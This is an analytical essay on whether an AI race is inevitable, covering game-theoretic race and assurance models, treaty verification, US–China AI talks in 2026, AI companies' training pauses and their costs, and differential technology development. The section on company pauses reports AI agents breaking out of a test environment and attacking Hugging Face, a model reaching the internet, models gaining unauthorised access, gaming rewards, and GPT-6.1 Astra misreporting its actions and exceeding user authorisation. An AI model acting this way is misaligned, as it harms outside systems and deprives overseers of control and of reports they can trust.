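Real developers can also choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team picks a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. A team that wins avoids disaster with probability *s*. Caution slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between them, and a disaster at 0.

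Suppose there are two teams, each knows how capable the other is, and the leader is ahead by an amount Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can just overtake it by choosing *s* − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects *s*(1 − *e*). It will therefore try to overtake unless

*s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

To stay ahead, the leader has to limit its safety precautions. With a lead of 0.2 and total enmity (*e* = 1), it chooses a safety level of 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.4, the chance falls to 50%. Neither team is stupid or wants a disaster, but the leader is careless because it knows the other team would be even more careless to catch up.

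*Racing to the precipice* finds that adding teams or increasing the enmity between them can make an AI race more dangerous, especially if taking risks matters more to winning than skill does. Surprisingly, information about capabilities also increases the danger, because a team that doesn't know it is behind has less reason to take risks.

### The Manhattan Trap

Some Americans want their government to build superintelligence in a project like the one that produced the atomic bomb. They assume that the first country to have superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that these assumptions are reasons not to race.

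If so, China and Russia would regard an American project as a threat to their existence. They might attack its data centres or chip factories before it was finished, hoping to keep the war limited. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also argues that a race would add to existing tensions and make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

Katzke and Futerman see two further dangers. The first is that an AI able to defeat a superpower would also be a mortal threat to its owner if the owner lost control of it. Such an AI could give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which is when it would be hardest to control. The second is that if the owner kept control, the few people in charge would have enough power to overthrow the democracy they were supposed to defend.

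They conclude that states are in a trust dilemma, also called an assurance game. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. If their table is read to match their text, a state that races alone gets 2 and its trusting rival gets 0. A state should then cooperate if it thinks there is more than a 1/9 chance, or about 11%, that its rival will too. This is why they think verification could work even if it were far from perfect. But that threshold depends on the 10 they assigned to mutual cooperation. In the game above, with *d* at 15%, the threshold was 67%.

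They also give an example in which a state would race. Suppose the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, and that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it. Suppose it also considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about national survival would then build superintelligence, even though doing so puts all of humanity at risk. If a treaty cut the chance of China building it to 5%, the same government would hold back.

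This is a strong reply to people who want a race for military reasons, but it only partly answers Barnett and colleagues. They predict full automation and expect countries to pursue it for economic growth, which doesn't require a sudden military advantage. Katzke and Futerman think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, since armies and ordinary businesses will use much the same systems. They hope only for a treaty on superintelligence, and countries could keep such a treaty while still automating most jobs.

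### How bad does the disaster have to be?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in a state's own interest. In its model, two states each choose to pause or race. Racing makes a state faster but brings a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. The result depends on who is ahead, how much the loser suffers, how uncertain the technology is, and the harm *C* from losing control, measured relative to the benefit of winning safely.

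In a winner-take-all race between two equally capable states with little uncertainty, the paper's formulas imply that both race if *C* is below about 1.6. If *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9, each will pause if the other does. Above 8.9, each pauses even if the other races. If the technology is twice as uncertain, these thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a state that might not win even if it races has less reason to take the risk.

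When one state is ahead, it may prefer to pause because it is likely to win without taking risks, while the state behind may race because it has no other way to catch up. The state that is behind may therefore find agreements hardest to keep.

The model's assumptions favor a moratorium, however. If both states pause, one of them still eventually gets superintelligence, and it is perfectly safe. An actual pause might not make the technology safe, or might give up its benefits for good. A determinist could also accept the whole model, because the pause in it only delays superintelligence. The paper is a preprint, and two of its seven researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban on superintelligence.

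Roussel and colleagues think governments are coming to believe that losing control of AI would do more harm than they had assumed, which would make a moratorium more likely. Much of their evidence is from 2023 and 2024, such as President Biden's executive order on AI safety and the international summit at Bletchley Park. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Concern about AI can also fall, and an agreement that depends on it could end after a change of government.

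### Disagreement about the danger

All of these results depend on what each side believes about *d*, which nobody can measure. Roussel and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. In the simple game above, refraining becomes worthwhile at exactly 10%. With those payoffs, the researchers surveyed are split roughly in half over whether this is a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game.

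*On Inevitability* responds to the worry about China by arguing that if Americans can understand why superintelligence would be catastrophic, so can the Chinese, and neither wants to destroy the world. That would be enough for restraint if both governments were convinced and each believed the other was. But suppose one puts *d* at 30% and the other at 5%. The optimistic government will build regardless of what its rival does. The worried one, knowing this, will build too, although it thinks the result is likely to be terrible.

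Verification can make up for some of this disagreement. Suppose monitors detect a violation with probability *v*, early enough for the other side to start building and catch up. A state that cheats then gets 1 − 10*d* if it is caught and 4 − 10*d* if it isn't, or 4 − 3*v* − 10*d* on average. Keeping the agreement is better when

10*d* + 3*v* > 1.

A government that puts *d* at 5% will keep to the agreement if the chance of detection is above 17%. One that thinks there is no danger will keep to it if the chance is above 33%, provided it trusts the other side. So the two governments don't have to agree about the danger as long as each can see what the other is doing.

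But detecting a violation helps only if the rival has time to catch up. If a secret project could win within weeks, detecting it would do little good, and *v* would in effect be close to zero. Even an overwhelming advantage leaves plenty of time to respond if it takes ten years to build, so speed is the condition in the narrower claim that most damages a treaty.

### Could inspectors tell?

Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about detecting a superintelligence project, which would need enormous data centres that satellites can see. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring built into the chips could also help. They draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections open enough to prove compliance often reveal military secrets. This problem is smallest when a weapon looks different from civilian equipment and is separate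 from the rest of the economy. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions.

That seems too hopeful. AI companies already train their commercial models in the largest data centres they can build, and satellite images can show the building but not what is running inside it. Inspectors would have to examine the training itself, which involves secrets that companies and armies want to keep. Biopreparat similarly used ordinary pharmaceutical work as cover. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that detection would get harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed far less computing power, and computing needs have been falling quickly.

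On the other hand, hiding a frontier project would mean hiding its chips, its electricity use and hundreds of researchers for a year or more. The simple game requires at most a one-in-three chance of detection, which seems achievable. Inspectors would probably find it much harder to agree on which training runs to forbid than to detect a hidden project.

### The United States and China in late 2026

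In September 2026, after Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington, their governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The two statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are almost identical, except that the White House writes "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where Beijing writes "AI".

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human judgment, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences.

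Trump and Xi met again that month in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this did not appear in any written statement. The reported agreement goes further than the one Biden and Xi made in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump called AI "almost completely good" but said it needed watching, and he opposes what he calls globalist regulation. He doesn't seem to put *d* above 10%.

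Neither the United States nor China has agreed to refrain from building anything or to accept inspections. A rule about human involvement in military decisions limits how armies use AI but not what companies develop. The United States still restricts China's access to advanced chips, although it licenses some sales.

The talks could still matter, depending on what the two sides tell each other. According to the race model, comparing the capabilities of their best AI models could make both sides less careful. Honest accident reports, however, would give each side evidence about *d* that it can't easily dismiss as the other's propaganda. Shared testing methods would also be useful later, because inspectors couldn't enforce a limit on dangerous models without an agreed way to recognise them.

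## What have AI companies done when caution cost them money?

No treaty restrained AI companies in 2026, so they had to decide for themselves whether to slow down. Several did, for days or weeks at a time, while competing for customers and investors. Their decisions are the closest thing to a direct test of whether AI development simply follows economic incentives, but outsiders can't easily tell how much a pause cost or why a company chose it.

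### OpenAI stops and restarts

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was also finding signs that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI gave both as reasons for slowing down. For two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold.

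*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its AI development over safety. Smaller training runs and work on products for customers continued. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). On 1 September, less than four weeks after its first public warning about Astra, it confirmed that the model had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety policy, and said the safeguards were now good enough to release it. It planned to limit Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first.

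The next pause came within the month. On 20 September a research model that should have been offline reached the internet during training. OpenAI stopped that run, then halted all training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, as Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports. During the pause it looked for other ways models could reach the internet and closed them. Training resumed on 1 October, after eleven days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the groups it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards,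 but the groups had not verified the repairs.

OpenAI also shelved a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model misreported its own actions more often than its predecessor and went beyond what users had authorised. "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off," said Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The news came out at an awkward time for the company, the day before its annual developer conference.

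But OpenAI kept most of what it had paid for. It expects to use the shelved model as the base for more training and for new models in the GPT-6 series, according to InfoCity's Russian-language report *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026). Customers could also buy two other new models that OpenAI had launched the week before, and the company said more would follow soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*.

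### Anthropic's quieter pauses

Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. Most of that training had resumed by then.

Anthropic also interrupted some of its work before anyone outside the company knew of a problem. In February it discarded three days of training on one model because the model was learning to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month, found faults in more than a tenth of the tasks, and returned those to use only after fixing them. Around the same time it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features.

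In mid-August, Anthropic still said it would not have to pause its most capable models if it followed its own safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this a reversal of roles, since Anthropic had been more cautious than OpenAI in public. Two weeks later, it turned out that Anthropic had paused some work as well. These accounts can both be true, because Anthropic had stopped particular kinds of training, not a whole model. But pauses are hard to count when each company decides what to call one. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) concluded that "neither is stopping".

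A longer delay followed in November. Anthropic postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also began waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a Freedom Bunker piece hostile to Anthropic, reports that no incident prompted the delay and that the company had put new frontier releases on hold until it got better at detecting misuse. Anthropic had released its latest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, a few weeks earlier, according to a Bulgarian news report, *Страх от загуба на контрол*.

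### Delays at Meta and at Washington's request

Meta's case is the hardest to assess. In September, ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg had cited Meta's delay of a Muse model over safety and security concerns, while implying that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down. Because the delay supported his argument that companies can look after safety on their own, there is reason to want evidence beyond his word about what it cost Meta.

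Some delays are only partly a company's own choice. Fortune (2026) reported in June that OpenAI was staggering the release of GPT-5.6 Sol after a request from the Trump administration, and that the government would approve customers before they got access. A company that depends on the government's goodwill has a material reason to agree to such a request, even if no law requires it.

| Decision | Length | Known or likely cost | What happened next |
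|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning, summer | Two weeks; largest run held until 28 August | Late research, extra security and monitoring | Training resumed |
| OpenAI slows Astra | Under four weeks from warning to clearance | A few weeks of sales at most | Released in September with limits |
| OpenAI halts work on its most capable models, September | 11 days | Idle or diverted researchers and chips | Resumed 1 October |
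| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | No release planned | Sales of one upgrade | Base reused for later models |
| Anthropic pauses higher-risk training | Several weeks | No reliable figure | Most resumed by 31 August |
| Anthropic delays its next pretraining run | At least six weeks | Possibly billions of dollars in later revenue | Due to start in January 2027 |
| Meta delays a Muse model | No reliable figure | No reliable figure | Described as a delay, not a cancellation |

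### How much did the pauses cost?

OpenAI says that its new security measures brought "great cost and delays" to its research. The only part of this with a dollar figure is the computing used to investigate the Hugging Face attack, which Forlini reports that experts put at between $4 million and $15 million. That is small next to OpenAI's revenue, which The Business Times reported in August was running at more than $40 billion a year. At that rate, OpenAI takes in $15 million in a little over three hours. Monitoring is a larger expense, and OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored models.

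Lost time could cost far more. Suppose a company's revenue doubles every year, and a pause sets its whole growth path back by *w* weeks. If it would have been earning *R* a year at some later date, its shortfall at that date is

*R* × (1 − 2^(−*w*/52)).

If *R* is $65 billion, a two-week setback would reduce revenue by about $1.7 billion a year, and a six-week setback by about $5 billion a year, for as long as growth continued at that speed. That value of *R* is roughly what Reuters, citing one source, reported for Anthropic's annualised revenue at the end of July.

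These figures are probably too high for the pauses of 2026, because the companies kept selling their existing models, stopped only part of their training, and had other useful work for their researchers. Anthropic paused some of its training during the summer and still had the highest-scoring model on the Artificial Analysis index at the end of September, so that pause can't have set it back very far. On the other hand, the formula leaves out customers who switch to a competitor during a delay and never return.

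In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "at many points" given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. The blogger thezvi answered in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company sometimes does the right thing at a cost, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no real choice. Neither gives an amount, so it is hard to say how much money any of these companies has been willing to lose.

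### When incentives won

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew a promise that would have cost it more than any of these pauses. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that under the new version the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published risk reports and plans, such as the *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which sets goals in areas including security and alignment.

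This is very close to what Barnett and colleagues would predict. The old promise would have mattered most in a close race, which is when the new policy allows the company to continue. Anthropic defended this reasoning in June, arguing that a pause by a single laboratory would only change who was in the lead. Quartz (2026) quotes it as saying that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous". A determinist would say the same, though Anthropic was arguing for a joint pause that each side could verify.

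OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, also committed it to pause development of a model that reached the Critical level while it worked out further safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed down, as the policy required, when it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached that level. So a promise can still influence what a company does after keeping the promise becomes expensive. OpenAI then started rewriting the policy. It says it wants to cover risks that arise during training as well as after release, and the new version could be stricter or looser.

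Revenue and investment kept growing throughout. Axios reported in late September, from unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. If that and the August figure are both about right, its sales grew by well over half in the weeks around its two pauses. In the newsletter that described its slower model development, OpenAI announced that it had joined a data-centre project in Ohio of about 8 gigawatts. OpenAI would not need all that power if it expected to stop for long. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November.

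Competitors didn't wait either. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four new Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. It also reports that Amodei considers a six-week delay "very substantial", because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart or more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. On his figures, six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of that lead over China.

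### Asking for a speed limit

A company that wants to slow down without falling behind its competitors can ask for rules that slow everyone. In July, after the attack on Hugging Face, staff at the leading developers began signing a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to deliberately pace AI development. The AI Daily Brief counted more than 1,100 signatories, including Amodei and several companies' chief scientists. Critics accused the signatories of trying to capture their regulators, of being naive about China, and of asking the government to stop work they could stop themselves.

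That last criticism is only partly fair. An engineer who signs can't stop her employer, and a chief executive who stops may only let a competitor take the lead. In an assurance game, someone who prefers joint restraint will ask for an agreement and keep building until there is one, but someone who only wants to look responsible can do the same.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei asked each company to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and the United States to seek coordination with China and other authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step, and by mid-October six METR researchers had such access to its new models, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. Amodei said that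 pacing didn't mean halting, and that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

Sam Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would also accept outside evaluators. Elon Musk endorsed the plan too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. If he is right, the industry would appear to slow down while companies kept improving their models internally.

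Trump rejected the idea, saying "Whoever wins AI wins," as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Trump promised the same day never to "stifle" AI.

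The accord may still slightly discourage companies from behaving badly, since journalists, employees and investors can hold them to what they signed. But it doesn't protect a developer that slows down alone.

In his November essay, Amodei asked Congress for a law that would, among other things, make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build its successor. Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days. If a company released a new model every four months, and all progress towards the next one stopped during the wait, 14 days would lengthen the cycle by about 12%, and 60 to 90 days by 50% to 75%. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models.

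The gap between 14 days and 60 is some of the best evidence of how competition affects a company that says it wants to be careful. It suggests that Anthropic will give up a little on its own and a good deal more if its rivals must do the same. A more innocent explanation is that the company wants to try a short wait before it formalises a longer one. Anthropic could support that explanation by lengthening the wait before any law passes.

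Some critics want much more. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported others' suspicion that he wants rules only rich companies can afford to follow, along with the charge that frightening scenarios are good marketing.

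### Conscience or self-interest?

A company may pause because its leaders don't want to hurt anyone. It may also fear lawsuits, new regulation, or the loss of customers and staff. Let *c* be the profit it gives up by pausing, *l* the amount by which the pause reduces its own expected losses, and *h* what its leaders would pay purely to avoid harming other people. It pauses if

*h* + *l* ≥ *c*.

An observer who sees the pause can infer only that *h* is at least *c* − *l*. Suppose a pause costs $1 billion and cuts the chance of a serious incident from 10% to 4%. If an incident would cost the company $20 billion, *l* is $1.2 billion, and even leaders who cared only about the company's finances would pause. If an incident would cost it $5 billion, *l* is only $0.3 billion, so its leaders must have been willing to pay at least $0.7 billion to protect others. Outsiders don't know these numbers,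 and people inside the companies can only guess at some of them.

Self-interest could explain most of what happened in 2026. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any of them might sue or complain to a regulator. GPT-6.1 Astra misled the people who would have paid for it, so shelving it could have been ordinary quality control. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, so another scandal would have come at a bad time. Even Anthropic's work before its incidents came to light had a commercial use, because models that cheat in training tend to be worse products and better security makes models harder to steal.

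The companies' reputations also predicted their behaviour poorly. OpenAI, which had suffered the worst incident, announced the first pause. If conscience were the main cause, the company with the stronger record of caution should have stopped first and for longest. Anthropic started checking its old tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its failure, and the Office of Rep. Casar complained that Anthropic's earliest incident had gone unnoticed for about three months. This pattern fits companies reacting to events and to each other better than a difference in values.

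Caution can also help AI companies keep and recruit staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs an AI safety nonprofit called Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort, and that more of its researchers would leave if it didn't pause. Several senior safety staff had already left. Amodei says that when new employees tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, those companies almost always become more interested in it.

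If Amodei is right, employees' consciences can give a company a financial incentive to be cautious. One resignation may change nothing, but the prospect of losing fifty researchers who are hard to replace gives even a cynical executive a reason to slow down. That prospect can have an effect even if nobody resigns. But Amodei has an interest in making this claim, and an applicant who wants a job at Anthropic has a reason to praise its safety practices whether or not they influenced her.

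### What would tell them apart

The clearest sign of conscience would be an expensive pause over a harm that nobody could trace to the company, or one that would fall on strangers long after its executives had left, because fear of lawsuits couldn't explain such a pause. If the company never publicised the pause and documents revealed it only years later, it would also be hard to call it marketing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* mentions that Anthropic has disclosed an internal model it has no plans to sell, but an unreleased model is evidence of restraint only if selling it would have been profitable.

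Internal estimates would be more useful than public statements. If Anthropic's finance team had written in October that a six-week delay would lose several billion dollars, with no expected savings from fewer accidents or happier staff, and the board had approved it anyway, that would be good evidence that the company's leaders accepted a real loss. A forecast that the delay would please investors would be evidence against this. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the news, but they had been trading for less than two weeks, and one morning's price change is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay itself.

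Changes in the law would provide another test. If Congress protected developers from lawsuits and they stopped pausing, fear of liability was probably the reason for the earlier pauses, but it probably wasn't if they paused just as often. Researchers could also compare companies that face similar risks, to see whether those that depend more on scarce safety researchers pause for longer.

A company's motive for slowing down matters less for predicting what gets built than for judging the people involved, because a pause delays a model just as much whether it comes from fear of regulation or from conscience. But the motive does affect how long the restraint lasts. A company that slows down to calm regulators will speed up again once they lose interest, while one whose leaders believe the danger is real has a reason to stay cautious, at least until competition makes that too expensive.

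### Does a pause of weeks count against inevitability?

Every pause in the table is consistent with Barnett and colleagues' argument, since each one either delayed a model or moved the work into a later one. By October OpenAI was training its most capable models again.

The pauses are not much evidence for their view, though, because the companies never tried to stop for good. Resuming work after a pause doesn't show that a company was unable to stop permanently. To learn whether choices can do more than delay AI, we would need cases in which developers tried to do more. Amodei says he would stop if he believed that AI could not be built safely, but he doesn't believe that, so nobody has seen whether his investors and competitors would let him.

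Two leading developers slowed down in 2026, and both were still at the front of the industry afterwards. This counts against the stronger claim, sometimes made, that competition is too fierce for any leading developer to slow down at all. These two could do so for at least a few weeks without falling behind, and possibly for much longer.

Repeated short pauses also add up. A company that stops for four weeks twice a year works 44 weeks out of 52. If it makes no progress during the pauses and doesn't catch up afterwards, a three-year project takes about six and a half months longer. That delay could matter a great deal to a claim with a deadline, such as the claim that AGI is 5-inevitable, but it doesn't affect the claim that AGI will come eventually.

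Anthropic's next decision could be more informative than any earlier one. According to Freedom Bunker, the company will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January. If pretraining starts on time, outsiders will learn little, because the company may have met its goals. If Anthropic waits another six months while Google and OpenAI sell better models and its own customers leave, the delay will be much harder to explain as good business.

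## If advanced AI will come anyway, what is left to choose?

Even if somebody will eventually build AI able to do virtually every job, people could still choose how to regulate it. Barnett and colleagues allow that people may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use, yet they conclude that "the only real choice" is whether to hasten the change or wait for others to start it. That doesn't follow, because passing a law that made companies test AI agents before selling them would be neither.

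Their two options describe the choice of an engineer with a job offer much better than that of a government. The engineer may only be able to accept or refuse, but a parliament can tax companies that automate, make them pay for the damage their systems do, or support people whose wages fall. These policies would change how full automation affects people, even if they didn't prevent it.

Even if full automation is inevitable, its date can matter a great deal. A lorry driver who is thirty today would lose her job at 44 if it arrived in 2040. A delay until 2060 would give her twenty more years of work and bring her close to retirement.

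### Four ways to leave an empire

In *Water Above the Ocean*, Keller compares AI with the end of British rule. Keller thinks Britain was bound to lose its empire because the country was too small and its distant colonies cost too much to govern. But the colonies left in very different ways. The Americans won independence quickly, by war. Canada and Australia gained theirs so gradually that it is hard to name a date. India's independence in 1947 came with a partition that displaced millions and killed hundreds of thousands, and India still has border disputes with two nuclear-armed neighbours.

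These countries already differed in many ways under British rule, so how they became independent can't explain everything that happened afterwards. Keller also attributes America's strong protection of free speech to the priorities of the 1780s, although American courts did little to enforce that protection until the twentieth century.

A comparison within one country is more convincing. In February 1947 the British government said it would leave India by June 1948. Lord Mountbatten, the last viceroy, brought the date forward to August 1947, which left a British lawyer, Cyril Radcliffe, about five weeks to draw the new borders. Historians disagree about whether a slower departure would have saved lives, since the violence had already begun. But even when independence was almost inevitable, people were still choosing the date, the borders and how many soldiers to send.

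Keller thinks people still have similar choices to make about AI. In Keller's view, AI will go better if democracies with free elections control it and pass laws aimed at the worst dangers, such as engineered plagues, without giving in to professions that want to protect their own jobs.

### Paying for solar power before it was cheap

Drago gives an example of people changing which technology was profitable. For decades solar panels were far too expensive to compete with coal. Governments subsidised them anyway, at first largely because fossil fuels would run out and later because of pollution and climate change. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, reports that the price of a solar module fell by about 20% each time the total number shipped doubled.

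Suppose solar power starts at five times the price of coal power, and its whole cost falls by 20% each time the total number of panels shipped doubles. It needs a little over seven doublings to match coal's price, because 0.8^7.2 is about 0.2. Total shipments therefore have to grow to roughly 150 times their starting level, and until then nobody will buy panels just to save money. Once Germany, Japan and other countries had paid for enough panels, many customers bought more for ordinary commercial reasons.

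Drago overstates the result when he says that renewables now supply close to half of the world's electricity. Ember, an energy think tank, put their share at about 32% in 2024. The world also burned a record amount of coal that year, so making a good substitute cheap doesn't by itself get rid of the harmful technology.

Solar power spread widely only when it became cheap, so a determinist can reply that incentives decided the outcome in the end. But political decisions helped make it cheap. Anyone predicting the future of energy in 1990 from prices alone would have expected coal to dominate.

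Drago wants companies to do something similar for AI that helps workers. Besides the narrow tools and cheaper assistants discussed earlier, he proposes giving each person a model that is trained on her own knowledge and works only for her. He fears that if companies start too late, AI that helps workers will end up like nuclear power, which he describes as once feasible but now too expensive compared with the alternatives.

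The comparison with solar power is seriously flawed because AI assistants and AI agents often run on the same models, whereas better solar panels don't make coal plants cheaper. A company whose assistant helps a million accountants can learn a lot about how to replace accountants, so a subsidy for assistants might speed up full automation. Drago's personal models would avoid some of this if workers really controlled their own data, but employers would have an obvious reason to ask for that data.

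### Changing the order of inventions

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom called the general strategy "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from other technologies. He thinks, as Barnett and colleagues would, that it is probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential. But he thinks people can affect how fast different technologies develop, and perhaps their order. For example, they can try to develop vaccines and sensors before anyone develops new biological weapons.

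The order in which technologies arrive matters even if they all arrive eventually. Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in ten years and the protection against it in fifteen, with a 4% chance of disaster in each unprotected year. The chance of a disaster during that five-year gap is 1 − 0.96⁵, or about 18%. If people bring the protection forward by two years and delay the dangerous technology by one, the gap shrinks to two years and the chance falls to about 8%. Delaying both by three years would leave the chance at about 18%, because the gap would still be five years.

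Speeding up a protective technology is also easier to organise than restraint. Restraint works only if everyone who could build a dangerous technology holds back, while a defence needs only one builder. If ten funders each have an independent 30% chance of paying for a good vaccine project, the chance that at least one does is 97%. Under the unilateralist's curse, a harmful action becomes more likely as more people are able to take it, and Sandberg points out that the same effect helps when the action is beneficial.

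He gives encryption as a clear example. A powerful enough quantum computer could break most of the encryption used today. Cryptographers anticipated this and developed methods that should resist it. The American standards agency published its first standards for these methods in 2024, before anyone was known to have such a computer.

People are often much worse at foreseeing harm. Hiram Maxim claimed that his machine gun would make war impossible. Soviet censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his research on radar reflection because they saw no military value in it, and American engineers then used it to design a stealth bomber. Sandberg also cites the Collingridge dilemma. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do, and by the time they know, it is hard to change.

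General-purpose technologies are especially difficult to steer because they have many uses. A model that helps design vaccines may also help someone design a pathogen. Safety research can have commercial uses too. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns from people's ratings of its answers, came partly from safety researchers and later helped make ChatGPT successful.

People can also accept the principle and draw opposite conclusions about AI. Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies worth speeding up, because it could help with other dangers and people would have to face its own dangers eventually. Many people who cite the principle today want to slow superintelligence down.

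*Differential technology development*, by Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, suggests that governments could use the idea when they fund research and regulate technology, and that it may be particularly promising for synthetic biology and AI. It seems most useful when the danger is specific and the protection has few other uses. Better screening of orders for synthetic DNA is a good candidate because it makes an attack harder without making pathogens easier to design. A broad goal like making AI safer is much harder to turn into a list of projects.

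### How early choices can fix a winner

Early choices matter more when they are hard to reverse later. Economists call a process path dependent when its outcome depends on what happened along the way. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagines an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. At first they choose more or less at random, but once one side gets far enough ahead, everyone joins it. An event as small as a dog running into the road on the first morning might have decided which side won.

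Arthur then builds a model in which two technologies, A and B, compete for adopters who arrive one at a time. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but they also gain from earlier adoptions, because technologies often improve as more people use them. Let n_A and n_B be the numbers who have already chosen each. With some made-up numbers, the payoffs could be:

| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
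|---|---|---|
| Someone who prefers A | 5 + n_A | 2 + n_B |
| Someone who prefers B | 2 + n_A | 5 + n_B |

Suppose the first four people to arrive all happen to prefer A, and choose it. The fifth prefers B, but A now gives her 2 + 4 = 6 and B only 5 + 0 = 5, so she chooses A as well. Her choice increases A's lead, so everyone after her chooses A too. If four people who preferred B had arrived first, everyone would have chosen B.

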